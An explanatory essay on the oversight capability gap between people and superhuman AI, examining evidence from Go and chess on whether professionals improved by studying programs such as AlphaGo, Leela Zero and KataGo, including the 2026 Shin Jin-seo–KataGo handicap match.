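# Can people oversee superhuman AI by learning from it?

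## What is the oversight capability gap, and how could teaching people narrow it?

People oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system by checking its work well enough to notice errors and correct or stop them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Such rules work only if the checkers know enough to tell a good output from a bad one, which becomes less likely as AI systems come to outperform them. One proposed remedy is for the checkers to learn from the systems. Most of the evidence that people can do this comes from Go and chess, where programs overtook the best human players years ago.

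Suppose an engineer at a power grid company approves the order in which crews switch off lines for maintenance each spring. This year an AI system drew up the schedule, and its earlier schedules turned out better than any her department had made. She notices that two lines feeding the same city go out in the same week, which she would never have planned. The schedule may rely on a pattern in summer power flows that makes this the safest week of the year, or it may contain a mistake that will black out the city. She has the authority to reject the schedule and time to think it over, but neither helps much because she doesn't know what makes a week safe for those two lines.

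The engineer's problem is an *oversight capability gap*, the difference between what a person must know to judge an AI system's work and what that person knows. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs, taken from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. The engineer has all of these except the knowledge.

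Oversight often fails for reasons other than a lack of capability. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They knew their subjects but were short of time, so lessons from the AI would have helped them little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, the "oversight gap", for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Too few reviewers, poor monitoring tools or a company that skips its reviews would all widen that gap. The capability gap is the part caused by limits in the overseers' own knowledge and skill, and it is the only part that teaching could narrow directly.

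### Bainbridge's irony, and what superhuman AI adds

Engineers met a version of this problem long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes it in chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, which usually means watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. But taking over is a skill that fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent enough time only watching may have become a novice again.

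The same goes for knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people build up by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Rusty skills matter most at takeover, when something has probably already gone wrong and the usual actions won't work. So automation leaves the supervisor with the hard cases but removes the routine work that would have prepared her for them. Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which the next generation would never acquire. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

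In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. They argue that supervising such agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. This is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. It takes experiments to determine how much today's AI causes deskilling, the loss of a person's own skill because a machine does the work that used to exercise it.

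To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge recommended a period of manual control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Practice can bring an operator back to a standard that people once met but not past it, which is a problem when the AI is *superhuman*, meaning better than the best people at a stated task, whatever its ability at others. The grid engineer could draw up schedules by hand every week of her career and still not know why those two lines should go out together.

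Bainbridge also described this problem. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria than the operator can, she cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear by what standard she should accept or reject those decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She suggested having the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Teaching would instead try to raise the operator's ability toward the computer's.

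### What there is to teach

Whether teaching people can narrow the gap depends on where the machine's advantage comes from. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing human knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have.

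If the grid schedule is good because the system compared ten million schedules and kept the best, the engineer can learn only the answer, since she can't compare that many herself. But the schedule might instead combine two facts she knows well, say the cooling effect of wind on power lines and the city's empty offices in August, in a way that had not occurred to her. She could learn that reasoning in a minute and use it next year. New knowledge, perhaps a pattern in the power flows that no engineer has ever described, would take longer to teach, but it could also help someone who thinks more slowly than the system. Schut and colleagues pursue only the new reasoning and the new knowledge, and treat the two together as "superhuman knowledge".

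In practice, a system's advantage comes from a mix of knowledge and computing power. AlphaZero, the game program that Schut and colleagues studied, chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. A student might understand the idea behind a move and still be unable to calculate the continuations that make it work. If much of a system's advantage comes from computing power, even perfect teaching will leave much of the performance gap open.

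Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know and M for what machines know. The two can overlap a lot. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. People also know things that the machine does not, written H − M. For teaching, the part that matters is M − H, or *machine-only knowledge*, which an AI system represents and uses but no person yet knows. This knowledge is useful only if someone can learn it, which is why Schut and colleagues took their material to grandmasters. A system can also have mistaken habits that no person shares, which makes oversight harder because such a mistake and a discovery look much the same to the engineer comparing her two power lines.

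### Doing, judging and explaining

Making a good schedule, recognising one and explaining why it is good are separate abilities, so the engineer does not have to match the system before she can check it. Oversight mainly needs *evaluation competence*, the ability to tell good AI output from bad. Explanation matters too, because a reviewer who can say what is wrong can convince a colleague or ask for a specific fix.

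*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) drew the same distinctions for language models. It compared how well a model wrote answers, how well it told flawed answers from sound ones, and how well it could help a person see a flaw. When the task was summarising one aspect of a text, the models were better at detecting poor answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. On simple addition, they were better at explaining flaws than at detecting them. The models are old now and the pattern varied by task, so the result is little evidence about current systems. It does show that a model can be better at judging answers than at explaining its judgments, which matters for anyone hoping to use an AI system as a teacher, because the system may act on something it cannot put into words.

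Checking a solution often takes far less work than finding it. The engineer might simulate the grid with both lines out and see whether anything overloads, without learning how the system found that week. But Saunders and colleagues warn that evaluation is not always easier. They give the example of a question about how to solve climate change, where checking the answer raises complex economic questions, which in turn lead back to predictions about the climate. Long plans are generally hard to evaluate too, because the test of a plan is what happens after someone approves it.

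The fairly modest hope is that teaching the overseer enough of what the system knows will keep her judgement competent, even though her own plans remain worse than the machine's. But she may not learn fast enough. If N is what she needs to know to judge the system's work and K is what she does know, the capability gap is N − K, and it shrinks only while K grows faster than N. Each new version of the system may raise N, and she may spend a year understanding this summer's schedule only to receive the next one from a system that works differently. She would then be a better engineer, but the gap would be wider. She might also learn to draw up better schedules without getting better at spotting a bad one. Improving people's abilities, narrowing the gap and making oversight more reliable are three different outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

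### Why the evidence comes from Go and chess

Few fields let anyone measure these things. Schut and colleagues give several reasons for using chess. Players have long developed and recorded its theory, so researchers have a fair idea of what humans know. Elo ratings, calculated from results against rated opponents, measure people and machines on one scale. Chess programs have also been superhuman for long enough that machine-only knowledge could have developed. Much of this also holds for Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and compete to surround territory.

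DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that changed Go, by combining two neural networks with a search through possible moves. The policy network proposes the next move, and the value network predicts the winner. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the program learned first from thousands of expert games and then from *self-play*, in which it played against versions of itself and adjusted towards whatever won. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

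A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, starting from random play. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting with only the rules of each game. This matters to people hoping to learn from such a program, because one that never copied people may well have found ideas they missed. But a network trained on one of these games cannot play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, so "superhuman" applies to only one task at a time.

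KataGo made this strength available to ordinary players. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play in 19 days, across 4.2 million games, on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu also put the code and the superhuman networks online. KataGo's training illustrates the computing-power advantage too. On the turns used to train the policy network, the program built a tree of 600, and later 1,000, positions before choosing a move.

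KataGo and similar programs are also used to measure how well people play. A *win rate* is a program's estimate of the chance of winning from a position. In KataGo, part of the network learned to predict whether the player to move would win, and the search refines that estimate by averaging over the positions it examines. If a player's win rate is 60% and her move lowers it to 55%, she has lost five percentage points. The network learned from games between copies of the program, so a 60% win rate does not predict the result of a game between two amateurs. The estimate can also be wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), for example, describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

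Go also provides a real example similar to that of the engineer and her schedule. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that Google DeepMind gives odds of 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The commentators were experts in full practice, yet if the rules had let them veto moves, they might well have vetoed one of the best moves of the match.

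*8 years later* (Lee, 2024) reports that Go players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves, strategies and ideas. We can check whether this helped by looking at the games they have played since 2016.

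## Did professional Go players make better decisions after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players began to choose better moves around 2016 and 2017, after decades of almost no change. The longest record comes from *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found the learning concentrated there. Professional games often run past 200 moves, so this leaves out most of each game.

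To score a move, Shin and colleagues had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and compared the two win rates. They call the score the *Decision Quality Index* (DQI):

DQI = 100 − (win rate of the program's move − win rate of the human move)

Suppose KataGo's move would give a player a 52% chance of winning, and she plays a different one that leaves her at 49%. She has given up three percentage points, so her DQI is 97. She would have scored 100 with KataGo's move, even in a game she was losing badly, because the index only compares the moves available to her at that moment.

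Shin and colleagues then estimated how DQI changed from year to year, adjusting for which players appeared in the record. Without that adjustment, a few strong newcomers could raise a year's value even if no player had improved. The adjusted DQI stayed nearly flat for 66 years, which surprised them, and then climbed. In the Go forum thread *AI makes humans better*, Knotwilg relays press figures showing that the yearly values were between −0.2 and 0.2 up to 2015 and averaged 0.7 from 2018 to 2021.

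### How large was the gain?

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players improved by trying new things. In each game, they identified the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. For example, if an earlier game had opened with the same nine moves in the same order, but none had continued with the same tenth, then move 10 was the novel move. After 2016, novel moves came sharply earlier, even though they should come later as the database grows and more openings have already been played.

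A regression then compared novel moves with all other moves, before and after superhuman programs arrived. The values below are in DQI points, relative to non-novel moves before AI.

| | Before AI | After AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | 0.505 | 1.113 |
| Deficit of novel moves | 0.608 | 0.093 | |

Before AI, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than ordinary moves; afterwards, they scored only 0.09 points lower. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to decision quality than known ones. Novel moves did improve more, but they still scored slightly lower.

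The study's title gives novelty more credit than this regression supports. Each game has only one novel move, so its extra gain of 0.515 points raises the average over 60 moves by less than 0.01. Moves classed as ordinary account for nearly all the improvement, but they include every move after the novel one, and those are also played in positions with no exact precedent. The regression therefore can't show how much players gained by breaking with tradition.

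A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move, over the 30 moves a player makes in the first 60, does not make her 18 points more likely to win. If both players improve equally, neither wins more often, and changes in win rate can't simply be added across moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) found in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* that Korean professionals lost an average of 3.52 percentage points per move, over about 108 moves each per game. These losses total 380 points. The total can exceed 100 because each mistake by her opponent gives a player back win rate that she can lose again.

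Win-rate gains are easier to add up as points of territory. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player estimates that a one-point mistake early in the game often lowers a player's win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. A gain of 0.6 percentage points is then worth 0.03 to 0.06 points of territory, and 30 such gains are worth one or two points. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the game stays close. White usually receives 6.5 or 7.5 points, called *komi*, to compensate for Black moving first. The improvement is therefore worth perhaps a fifth of the first-move advantage, which is modest but enough to decide a close game.

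### Did players just memorise the program's moves?

A player could get a better DQI by memorizing the openings the program plays most often, without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

Shin and colleagues first removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had also improved, which we would not expect if copying explained the whole improvement. They then split the games into blocks of ten moves and found that decision quality had risen for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had left every recorded sequence, so players could hardly have memorised the best move for the exact position.

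Another test examined how players replied when both sides had followed KataGo's preferred moves until the opponent departed from them. A player who had only memorised the sequence would not know how to respond, yet these replies also improved after AI arrived.

The remaining tests concerned novelty. Novel moves came earlier even when Shin and colleagues counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. They also generated 600,000 moves by having KataGo play itself, and inserted them into the record just before superhuman AI arrived, so that a human move copied from one of these sequences would no longer count as new. The novelty trend hardly changed. Shin and colleagues concluded that memorisation could not fully explain either trend.

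These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which a player recites a sequence for the whole board. But Go players mostly memorise *joseki*, standard exchanges in one corner, and the corners have little to do with each other early on. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, written by a Go player, describes a practice game in which the position had no precedent in an online database from move 7. Through move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

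This weakens most of the tests. A game can be new as a whole while each of its corners is familiar, so good play after move 20 doesn't show that players are thinking independently. They may also already know the opponent's unexpected move. According to the same player, an early position usually has more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and experts know many of them, so a player may reply from memory to KataGo's second or third choice as easily as to its first. Removing exact matches doesn't solve this, because memorised second choices stay in the data.

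The inserted games help less than one might expect from 600,000 moves, because at 60 moves per game that is only 10,000 games. A player could copy all four corners from a program and still combine them in a way that none of those games contained.

Corner play supports the critic. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight alternating moves in a corner across nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. After strong Go programs became public, their share rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never used soon accounted for 18.7%.

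Professionals were playing fewer different corner patterns, while their games were diverging from previous games at an earlier move. Both can be true because many of the popular patterns were new to human play, and players could combine them in many ways. A higher novelty score is therefore poor evidence of independent invention.

Copying a pattern well may still take skill. Choi and colleagues found that the top tenth of players converged on the new patterns more than the bottom tenth. They suggest that strong players are better at working out why a program's move is good and how to follow it up, but the best players may also simply study more. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from recall and how much from understanding, though the corner data suggest that recall played a large part.

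### Where in the game did players improve, and which players?

A second large study, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), found the same improvement using a different program to score the moves. It analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games played between 2015 and 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. The scoring program was Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method.

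The first public Go program stronger than the best humans came out in February 2017. Before then, professionals' moves averaged 2.47 percentage points below the program's best. Afterwards, that gap shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or about 30%. Choi and colleagues estimate that the gain grew from about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release to as much as 1.3 points. The number of large mistakes, meaning moves at least ten points below the program's best, also fell by about a third.

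Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was largest in the opening and shrank as they averaged over more of the game. Their most precise evidence is a comparison of players under 27 with older players. The younger group improved by 0.203 points per move more than the older group over the first 30 moves, but by an average of only 0.050 more over the first 180. These averages imply that the younger group's additional improvement was only about 0.02 points per move over moves 31 to 180.

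Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. A nearly empty board offers so many options that players had relied on convention, which left a program plenty to correct. Repetition would explain it just as well, because the same openings come up often and players can reuse what they learn, while a fight in the middle of the board may never recur. Professionals also began to spend less time thinking about standard patterns and more about the later stages, but their later play shows little measurable gain.

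Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Weaker professionals gained somewhat more than stronger ones, with improvements of up to 49.3% in the bottom groups and 44.8% in the top tenth. The result for the top tenth matters most for oversight because these players had few or no human teachers better than themselves and still learned from a program.

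Choi and colleagues had no record of who used the programs or how much, so they used age and nationality as stand-ins. They expected younger players and players in China and South Korea to have adopted the programs more.

### AlphaGo's games or the tools that followed?

Players could study AlphaGo's published games from 2016, but they couldn't use the program to analyze their own. Public programs such as Leela Zero later let them enter any position and see several candidate moves, a win rate for each, and the moves likely to follow.

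Shin, Kim and Kim used this sequence of events to find out what players had learned from. They scored 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and compared three periods: before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, between that match and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, and after the release. Decision quality barely changed in the middle period, even though from February 2017 players could learn from an earlier public program, Leela, as well as from AlphaGo's games. It improved markedly in the last period.

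Watching a superhuman player was not enough to improve the decisions of Korean professionals as a group, but there are individual exceptions. Fan Hui, the European champion, told Wired that his matches against AlphaGo changed how he saw Go, and Scientific American reports that his world ranking rose afterwards.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need to see the AI's "reasoning processes" and not only its actions. That wording is rather strong, because a display of win rates and likely continuations shows a player which move is better and what might come next, but gives no reason in words. The new tools also differed from AlphaGo's games in that players could ask about their own mistakes and get an answer immediately, as often as they liked. In the thread that Knotwilg started, another player, jeromie, suggests that this made experiments safer. Someone who tries a new idea and loses can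 now check whether the idea was bad or whether she made a mistake later. The study can't separate the value of seeing continuations from the value of unlimited feedback.

South Korea's mandatory military service provides something close to a control group. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professional players in service had little access to Go programs. Shin, Kim and Kim compared those who had gone at least six months without access with players outside the military. After Leela Zero's release, the players with access improved, while the soldiers' play stayed about the same.

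Besides lacking the software, soldiers have less time to train and can enter a tournament at most once a month. But soldiers before 2017 had the same limits on training and competition, so lack of practice alone doesn't explain why the two groups separated only after the release. A bigger problem is that soldiers seldom compete and so produce few moves to score. A modest improvement among them could easily have gone unnoticed.

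### Was AI the cause, and is a program a fair judge?

By 2018 nearly every professional could use a superhuman program or play against someone who did. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no clean control group. The evidence that AI caused the improvement comes from several weaker comparisons that agree with each other.

The timing suggests that the programs helped players improve, since decision quality had been flat for 66 years and rose just as they arrived. Younger and older players also followed parallel trends before 2017 and then diverged. To check whether practice with any computer program would have had the same effect, Choi and colleagues looked at Crazy Stone, a weaker program released in 2015. Its Elo rating was just under 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans. They found no improvement after its release, so the strength of the later programs seems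 to have mattered.

Cheating could also raise the scores. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, which makes each game an *unaided test* of what people can do without AI after learning from it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a 2020 preprint, applied its measure of adaptation to a professional match in which AI-aided cheating had occurred. But cheating would have to be very common to explain a rise that appears across thousands of games and in several countries.

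These comparisons make it likely that learning from AI caused most of the measured improvement. It is less certain how much better the players became, because the programs used to score their moves are the same kind they learned from. If these programs all overrate some opening, a player who copies it will score higher without playing any better.

Choi and colleagues treat the growing match between human moves and Leela Zero's suggestions as evidence of learning. The trend is good evidence that players adopted moves from programs, but it would appear even if some of those moves were bad. This is possible because Go programs make mistakes, and KataGo, for example, is known to misjudge certain positions.

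The problem is probably small on average. These programs beat every professional, so the moves they rate highly must mostly be good, and large drops in win rate usually mark real mistakes. The problem is more worrying for the small differences that make up much of the opening gain, because a program may rate one opening half a point above another when its ratings aren't that accurate.

Game results offer a partial check because they don't depend on KataGo's evaluations. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues estimated the younger group's gain at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that gain. The rest may reflect better play later in the game, or simply that young players were getting stronger while older ones declined. A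 cleaner test would have professionals play a program of fixed strength, with a handicap to keep the games close. A handicap match in 2026 was somewhat similar.

### Was the effect minimal?

The Go player who criticised the memorisation tests goes further, concluding from the same data that AI has had "a minimal impact on human performance". The player argues that the first 60 moves almost never decide a game. In a typical tournament game, this player makes only five to ten real decisions during those moves and plays the rest from theory. If professionals improved only in that phase, they have memorised better openings but are no better at the later play that decides who wins.

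The critic's argument relies on misreading the 2021 study as showing improvement only up to move 60 of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim counted each player's moves separately and found improvement in each player's first 50, or roughly the first 100 moves of the game. Their games averaged 216 moves, so players improved over nearly half the game. The 2023 study reports gains only up to move 50 of the game. Nobody has found a clear improvement in the second half.

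The critic also points out that when one side is far ahead, even a large mistake hardly changes the win rate. DQI may therefore miss real progress late in a game, which makes the missing late gain harder to interpret. Better openings could hide progress too. If both players now reach the middle of the game on more equal terms, each later mistake lowers the win rate more than it used to, and players who make fewer or smaller mistakes may seem not to have improved. To settle this, researchers could score the same games by points of territory lost.

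Professionals' shortfall in the opening fell by about 30%, which is too large a gain to call "minimal". Their openings were better even if they had memorised them. But the critic is probably right that players improved most where positions repeat and memory helps. The grid engineer who learned in the same way would know which lines can safely be out of service together in an ordinary spring. She would be much less prepared for a schedule unlike any she had studied, where her judgement would matter most.

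## How far behind Go and chess programs are the best players today?

Shin Jin-seo, who tops the world Go rankings, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul in July 2026. He had a head start in every game, because he didn't think he could win without one. The match gives a rough measure of how far the best player is behind a strong program, but not of how much players have learned, because programs have improved as well.

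Players may have learned a great deal from AI even if the gap between them and the best programs has grown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best player was 10 points of territory weaker than the best program in 2016 and is 20 points weaker now. If the best player would be 30 points weaker without AI study, then study has gained them 10 points. We can measure today's gap with a match, but we can only estimate what it would be without AI study, because nearly every professional has studied with AI.

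### The match between Shin and KataGo

Go players even out differences in strength with *handicap stones*. In a two-stone handicap game, Black puts two stones on the board before White plays, and White receives only half a point of komi. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz, in *go lives*, that this is like giving Black one and a half extra turns. Programs estimate that Black starts about 18.5 points ahead, and Morse values a full extra stone at about 14 points. A player who takes two stones against a program and wins about half the games is roughly two stones, or 18 points, behind it.

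Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. But Shin says in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that 20 seconds is enough for KataGo to find its best move every time.

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the opening game, he had not prepared for KataGo's second move. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that the move may have lost the program about a point but made a month of his preparation useless. At move 103 Shin tried to split White's groups, and the program's estimate turned in White's favour for the first time. He resigned 28.8 points behind.

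Two days later Shin and KataGo followed a standard corner sequence from the AI era for more than 50 moves. Shin made no mistakes in it, and it settled a quarter of the board, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. That left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin later cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed. In the deciding game he played quietly and concentrated on territory. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, The Korea Times reported.

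| Game | Result for Shin | Points lost from the 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | resigned, 28.8 points behind | about 47 |
| 19 July | won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | won by 11.5 points | 7 |

Memorised moves clearly helped Shin. Morse says that Shin knew the long corner sequence from studying KataGo's own answers. KataGo doesn't account for what a human opponent might have memorised, and it entered a complicated fight that Shin already knew how to play. Shin did not rely on the known flaw that adversarial attacks on KataGo exploited, which further training has largely repaired.

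### How large is the gap now?

Shin lost only 7 points in the last game, about as many as White normally gets as komi. Morse doesn't believe this makes Shin competitive with KataGo when he plays first and gives no komi, although it would seem to. Shin was deliberately giving up small amounts of territory to simplify the position, which a player can do safely with an 18-point lead but not in an even game. Shin also observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which makes a lead easier to protect.

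Three games are also too few to measure a player's chance of winning accurately. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three in about 22% of matches, and a player with an 80% chance would do so in about 90%. The result is compatible with either, and Shin himself said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones.

His practice games add some evidence. Shortly before the match, he said in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* that before the invitation he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and never won with two, but that he began to win more often as he prepared. After the match he told Seoul Shinmun that he had not won any two-stone practice games, even against weaker settings. The accounts conflict about his preparation, but in both, two stones were not enough at the start. The gap was then between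 two and three stones, or roughly 18 to 32 points, and by July it may have been close to two stones.

Most professionals are further behind. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who start with two stones. Those games allow only a minute per move, so professionals would probably do better in a long match. But Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착”* reports that professionals have lost to KataGo after starting with three stones, and some after starting with four. Programs estimate that Black, the player with the extra stones, has a 99% chance of winning from a two-stone start if Black plays as well as the program.

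KataGo could also have been harder to beat. According to Morse, it did not calculate during Shin's turns, and some of its features for handicap games were set lower than they could have been. Wu's project developed those features by training copies of KataGo that examined many positions against copies that examined few. As a result, with the handicap setting on, KataGo tends to play aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer wrongly. The sponsors intend to use stronger settings in future matches, and two stones may no longer be enough to beat it.

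Before the match, Shin told reporters that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game," meaning one without a handicap. Afterwards he said this would remain impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal.

Morse thinks that most of the program's advantage is in judgement rather than calculation. He thinks Shin was the better calculator in all three games. But Shin might follow two lines of play to the end, one leaving him ahead by seven points and the other by nine, and be unable to tell which was which. KataGo can compare the two much more accurately. This is one teacher's reading of three games, and KataGo reportedly examines about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, so its search surely helps. But if he is right, the best player is weakest at judging positions, which is also what an overseer has to do. Professionals have looked up the programs' judgements for years and still can't match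 them.

### Has the gap grown since 2016?

Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to AlphaGo in 2016, and Shin won 2–1 ten years later, but these results don't show that people are catching up. Lee played without a handicap and against a much weaker program. Google DeepMind's later AlphaGo Zero beat the version he faced 100–0. Asia Today reports that KataGo is probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero too, although nobody can compare them directly because AlphaGo no longer plays.

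The two men also prepared differently. Lee has written that he underestimated AlphaGo and expected to win easily. Shin knew how strong his opponent was and could run KataGo at home. The size of the gap in 2016 is also uncertain, because a program exactly as strong as Lee would have won at least four of five games about 19% of the time.

A better measure of learning would be whether today's best players can beat the program that beat Lee. Shin says in Dong-Ilbo's *‘신공지능’ 신진서 9단 “두고싶은 수와 AI 수 비교하며 몇년 씨름”* (2026) that he thinks he would have a chance. In a forum thread, *5-year retrospective of AI* (2021), one Go player thought it sounded right that several people had already matched or passed the 2016 program. Another suspected that the program's rating was simply based on an assumed 80% win rate against someone of Lee's strength, which is a lead of about 240 Elo points. A player that much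 stronger than Lee was in 2016 would be AlphaGo's equal, but the estimate would rest on a five-game match.

In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 장 (2026) reports that Lee called the difference between himself and Shin the difference between heaven and earth. Lee said he would now need handicap stones against Shin, and attributed this to the progress of AI. But Lee retired in 2019 and has presumably lost some strength. Shin may also be more talented, in which case he would have been better than Lee without any program.

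The best players may have caught up with the AlphaGo of 2016, but nobody has shown it. Researchers could still measure future progress by having professionals play the same early version of KataGo, on the same hardware, every few years. If the professionals needed fewer handicap stones each time, that would be evidence of learning, since the opponent would not have changed.

### How large would the gap be without AI study?

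Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said that if people had not kept learning for ten years, "even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult." Shin managed with two stones, so if Park is right, a decade of study was worth at least one stone, or about 14 points.

That is far more than the one or two points by which the average professional's opening moves seem to have improved. Part of the difference may be real, because Shin is not an average professional and the opening figures leave out most of the game. But knowledge of KataGo's habits is also especially useful against KataGo. Shin can play AI-era corner sequences from memory, while a professional who had never seen one would be lost. Against a human opponent, that knowledge might help much less.

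Park was also speaking after a surprising win and had no way to test his claim. A full stone is probably too high an estimate of how much professionals have improved at Go in general, but it is more believable as an estimate of how much Shin has improved at playing KataGo.

### What happened in chess?

Chess players have trained with computers for much longer than Go players have. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) puts the world champion's Elo rating at close to 2,900. The strongest programs are rated above 3,500 on lists based on games between programs. With a gap of 600 points, the champion could expect about one draw in 16 games and no wins. This is only a rough guide, because people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents.

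Gaessler and Piezunka studied an earlier period, when computers were still catching up with human players. Shops in Western Europe began selling chess computers in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get them until 1989, partly because of a Western trade embargo, so the researchers could use Soviet players as a comparison group. They followed about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

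The two groups developed similarly before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989. On average, access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points. Against a previously equal opponent, this gain raises the expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. Regular users probably gained more, because the study had no record of who owned a computer and counted everyone in a region as having access.

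Western and Soviet players differed in many other ways, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for a more specific sign of computer training. Because early machines always opened the same way as White, people usually played White against them. The players improved more with White than with Black, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Only players weaker than the best machine on sale benefited. This mattered little for amateurs, but grandmasters had to wait until the machines were good enough to learn from, and by then the machines were about to overtake them. Between 1977 and 2000 the best commercial models improved by many hundreds of Elo points, from amateur strength to grandmaster level and above. The average gain of 11 points is small by comparison, even if dedicated users gained several times as much.

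Players with access to computers also became worse at turning an opponent's serious mistake into a win, compared with players without access. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who trained with them saw fewer careless errors. They didn't observe the training, and the early machines must have made plenty of bad moves. But the result suggests that a strong and consistent training partner can leave people short of practice at exploiting mistakes.

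### What ten years of study achieved

Few people will ever have better conditions for learning from an AI system than professional Go players. The rules are clear, the programs are free and give an answer within seconds, and the players study full-time. Shin told Dong-A Ilbo that for two or three years from 2018 he spent about 90% of his study time on AI. He compared the move he wanted to play with the program's move and tried to work out why the program recommended that one.

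Even so, the gap between the best player and the best programs has probably grown. Lee could win one even game in five in 2016, but Shin now doesn't expect to win any. Studying has almost certainly kept the gap smaller than it would otherwise be, perhaps by a stone against KataGo and by less in general.

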